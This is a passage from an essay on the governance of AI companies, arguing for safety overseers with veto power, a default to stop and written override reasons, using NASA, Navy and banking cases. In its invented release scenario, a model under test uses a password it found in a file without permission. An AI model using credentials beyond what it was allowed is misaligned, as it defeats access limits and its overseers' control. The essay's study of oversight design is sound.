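| Default to stop, with written reasons for any override | Voicing and holding | Several telling cases, few measurements |

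Seniority gets an overseer into the meetings where decisions are made, as it did for NASA's engineering director in Houston. But the dismissals of three-star military lawyers suggest that it does little to ensure that a decision to stop stands. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, argues that senior members matter most on boards that can only advise, because company leaders take them more seriously. An overseer with a binding veto should need less rank, since the veto doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

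A separate reporting line lets an objection bypass the manager it concerns. Wells Fargo illustrates the risk of not having one, though the best statistical comparison of risk officers' reporting lines covers only 13 banks. The managers in that separate line also need real control over pay and appraisals, as the case of Boeing's engineers shows.

Legal protection against removal can work but come too late. The officer in the Leistritz case lost her job in 2018, and the CJEU ruled in 2022. Few people would risk four years in court over a doubtful product launch. Schuett and colleagues would let a company remove members of an ethics board only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of their decisions. Such a rule restricts the company before it dismisses anyone, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to speak.

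Staff and money determine how much an overseer can find out. In 1990 government auditors found that NASA's local safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they checked, and the Columbia board found the same problem 13 years later. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies US Air Force rockets before launch, has 2,200 technical staff and no launch schedule to meet. The Columbia board reported that 2.9 per cent of the Air Force's launches failed, against 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. Different rockets and bigger budgets could explain part of that gap. Schuett and colleagues prefer that an AI ethics board be funded indirectly and years in advance, as Meta funds the board that reviews its content decisions.

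Information matters even more, because an overseer can't stop a danger it doesn't know about. In the 1990s NASA moved from close "oversight" of its shuttle contractors to looser "insight", and more than halved the number of mandatory inspections. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can also delay information or bury it in long documents, so they advise ethics boards to get to know a few trusted employees. An AI overseer would need at least access to the current version of the model, the raw test results and notice of any late change.

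A second channel may not be enough when a boss blocks bad news. NASA had an anonymous reporting system before Columbia, and staff still struggled to get dissent to senior managers. Such a system is also slow, and Rocha needed a picture within days.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives some AI overseers a stronger channel for reporting danger. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by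 clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety lead who only wants another week of tests may not be protected. But the law also protects people who report violations of it, and it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. So an overseer who can point to a breach of the framework has a better claim to protection than one who relies on judgement alone.

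A default to stop helps most when nobody speaks up. At Ham's meeting, three seconds without a question were enough to close the matter. If managers had needed a signed statement that the wing was sound, Rocha could have withheld his signature without challenging anyone. He later wondered whether his team should have filed a formal request, known as a chit, which would have forced an official reply. Requiring written reasons for an override also helps, because somebody then has to put their name to the decision to continue.

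The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a strict default. A programme manager can't relax a requirement unless both the body that owns it and the body that verifies compliance approve. But people can ignore a default, as pilots do when they land from unstable approaches. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is too recent to have much of a record.

### Objections to giving overseers a veto

One objection to giving an overseer a veto is that it could change who gets the job. In an online discussion of OpenAI's safety plans, one participant suggested giving a veto to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team. Another replied that a company would choose more carefully whom to appoint to a post with a veto, and might pick someone less cautious, less independent or less knowledgeable. An adviser who spots problems and has to argue about them could then do more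 good than a veto holder who doesn't spot them.

An independent adviser can stop more serious faults than a more compliant overseer with a veto, but only if leaders listen often enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the adviser notices 80 per cent of serious faults and persuades the company to act on half of those, which stops 40 per cent of the total. The veto holder notices 30 per cent and blocks them all. The veto holder does better if leaders act on less than 37.5 per cent of the adviser's warnings, and they are likely to listen least when they have the most to lose from a delay.

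The objection is strongest if the people whom the overseer might stop also appoint it. For the Navy's reactors, the two secretaries need the president's approval to appoint a director, who may then stay in office longer than all three of them. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board is more independent if it chooses its own later members. To show how much the choice of the first members matters, they cite Google, which shut down an outside AI council a week after announcing it, after protests over some of the members.

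High rank can also distance an overseer from the facts. Ham was senior enough to order pictures of the wing but did not know who wanted them or why. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer had a similar problem. This is a good argument against relying on one senior person, but overseers don't have to be junior. A company can let a tester who knows the model place a short hold, and have a senior overseer who can get the chief executive on the phone defend it.

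A third worry is that managers will bypass an overseer who stops work too often, either by sending work around the overseer or by calling a launch something else so that it needs no approval. A company can bypass even a board that has no veto. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

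Short holds reduce this risk because they are cheap. Suppose a day's delay costs a company $2 million and the harm would cost $500 million. If a hold would prevent the harm, a one-day hold is worth placing when the chance of harm exceeds 0.4 per cent. A 30-day hold costs $60 million, so the chance must exceed 12 per cent. An overseer should therefore be able to stop a launch briefly on weak evidence, but should need better evidence to extend the stop. The company should also count unnecessary holds, but expect a few false alarms from an overseer that catches real dangers.

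A veto moves power away from the people who answer for the result, such as a commander or a chief executive. An overseer may block something useful and never have to account for the harm done by the delay. Schuett and colleagues accept that an ethics board with substantial powers would itself need oversight.

Allowing overrides only with written reasons is a reasonable compromise, because command keeps the final decision but can't overrule the overseer without leaving a record. But if the chief executive can override alone, the veto is only advice to them. Requiring a second signature from a board member would preserve more of the veto. The overseer's protection also needs limits, and the European court's are sensible. Protection should end if the overseer is no longer competent, does the job badly or has a conflict of interests.

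### The day before a release

In another invented case, an AI company plans to release a model at ten on Thursday morning. Amira leads a safety team of four and is three levels below the chief executive. On Wednesday her team finds that in 3 of 40 test runs, the model got stuck on a task and, without permission, used a password it had found in a file.

Suppose first that Amira can only advise. Her team finds the fault at noon, and only by luck, because nobody told her that researchers had changed the model on Monday. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent, and more runs would need computers that the release team is using. She is about 60 per cent sure that the fault is serious. In the threshold model, a junior overseer with little chance of success and a lot to lose has to be 75 per cent sure before objecting, so she writes that password handling "may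 merit follow-up". Her manager, whose bonus depends on launching on Thursday, puts the comment on page nine of the launch notes. The chief executive reads only the first page and approves the release.

If Amira is braver, she objects outright. The head of the release replies that the last model sometimes did the same thing, and that a fix will be ready in two weeks. He may be right, and she has no data to answer him with. The model goes out on time, and her spring appraisal mentions poor judgement about priorities.

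With the seven elements in place, Wednesday goes differently.

1. *Noticing.* An automatic notice told Amira's team about Monday's change, so they have the results by nine in the morning. They use their own computers for 400 more runs and see the fault in 26. The true rate is now probably between 4 and 9 per cent.
2. *Voicing.* The release needs her written clearance by six in the evening. She withholds it and attaches the numbers. She doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness.
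3. *Reaching.* She reports to a head of safety who sits one level below the chief executive and answers to a committee of the board. If the head of safety were slow to act, Amira could contact the committee herself.
4. *Holding.* The release stays on hold unless the chief executive gives written reasons for going ahead and the committee's chair signs them too.
5. *Keeping the post.* The company can't dismiss or move Amira without showing the committee a serious reason unconnected with the hold.

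Suppose that, in the threshold model, this raises her chance of success to 70 per cent and lowers the personal penalty from 30 to 10. She then needs to be only about 7 per cent sure, since $10/(0.7 \times 200) \approx 0.07$. The chief executive might postpone the release for two days while engineers block the model's access to stored passwords. Or he and the chair might decide, perhaps wrongly, that the fault is tolerable and sign the override at nine that evening.

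Some pressures would remain even with all seven elements in place. Amira and her team own shares in the company, and a rival is releasing its own model on Friday. No rule can make her sure that 26 failures in 400 runs matter, and Rocha's doubts about his own analysis would have troubled him at any rank. The release head could call Thursday's launch a "limited preview" and argue that previews need no clearance. Amira's colleagues could stop telling her things over lunch, and no court would treat that as a penalty.

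After the company has gone a few years without an incident, somebody will also propose that small updates no longer need clearance from Amira's team. The proposal will sound reasonable, and by then she may be tired enough of Wednesday evenings to agree.
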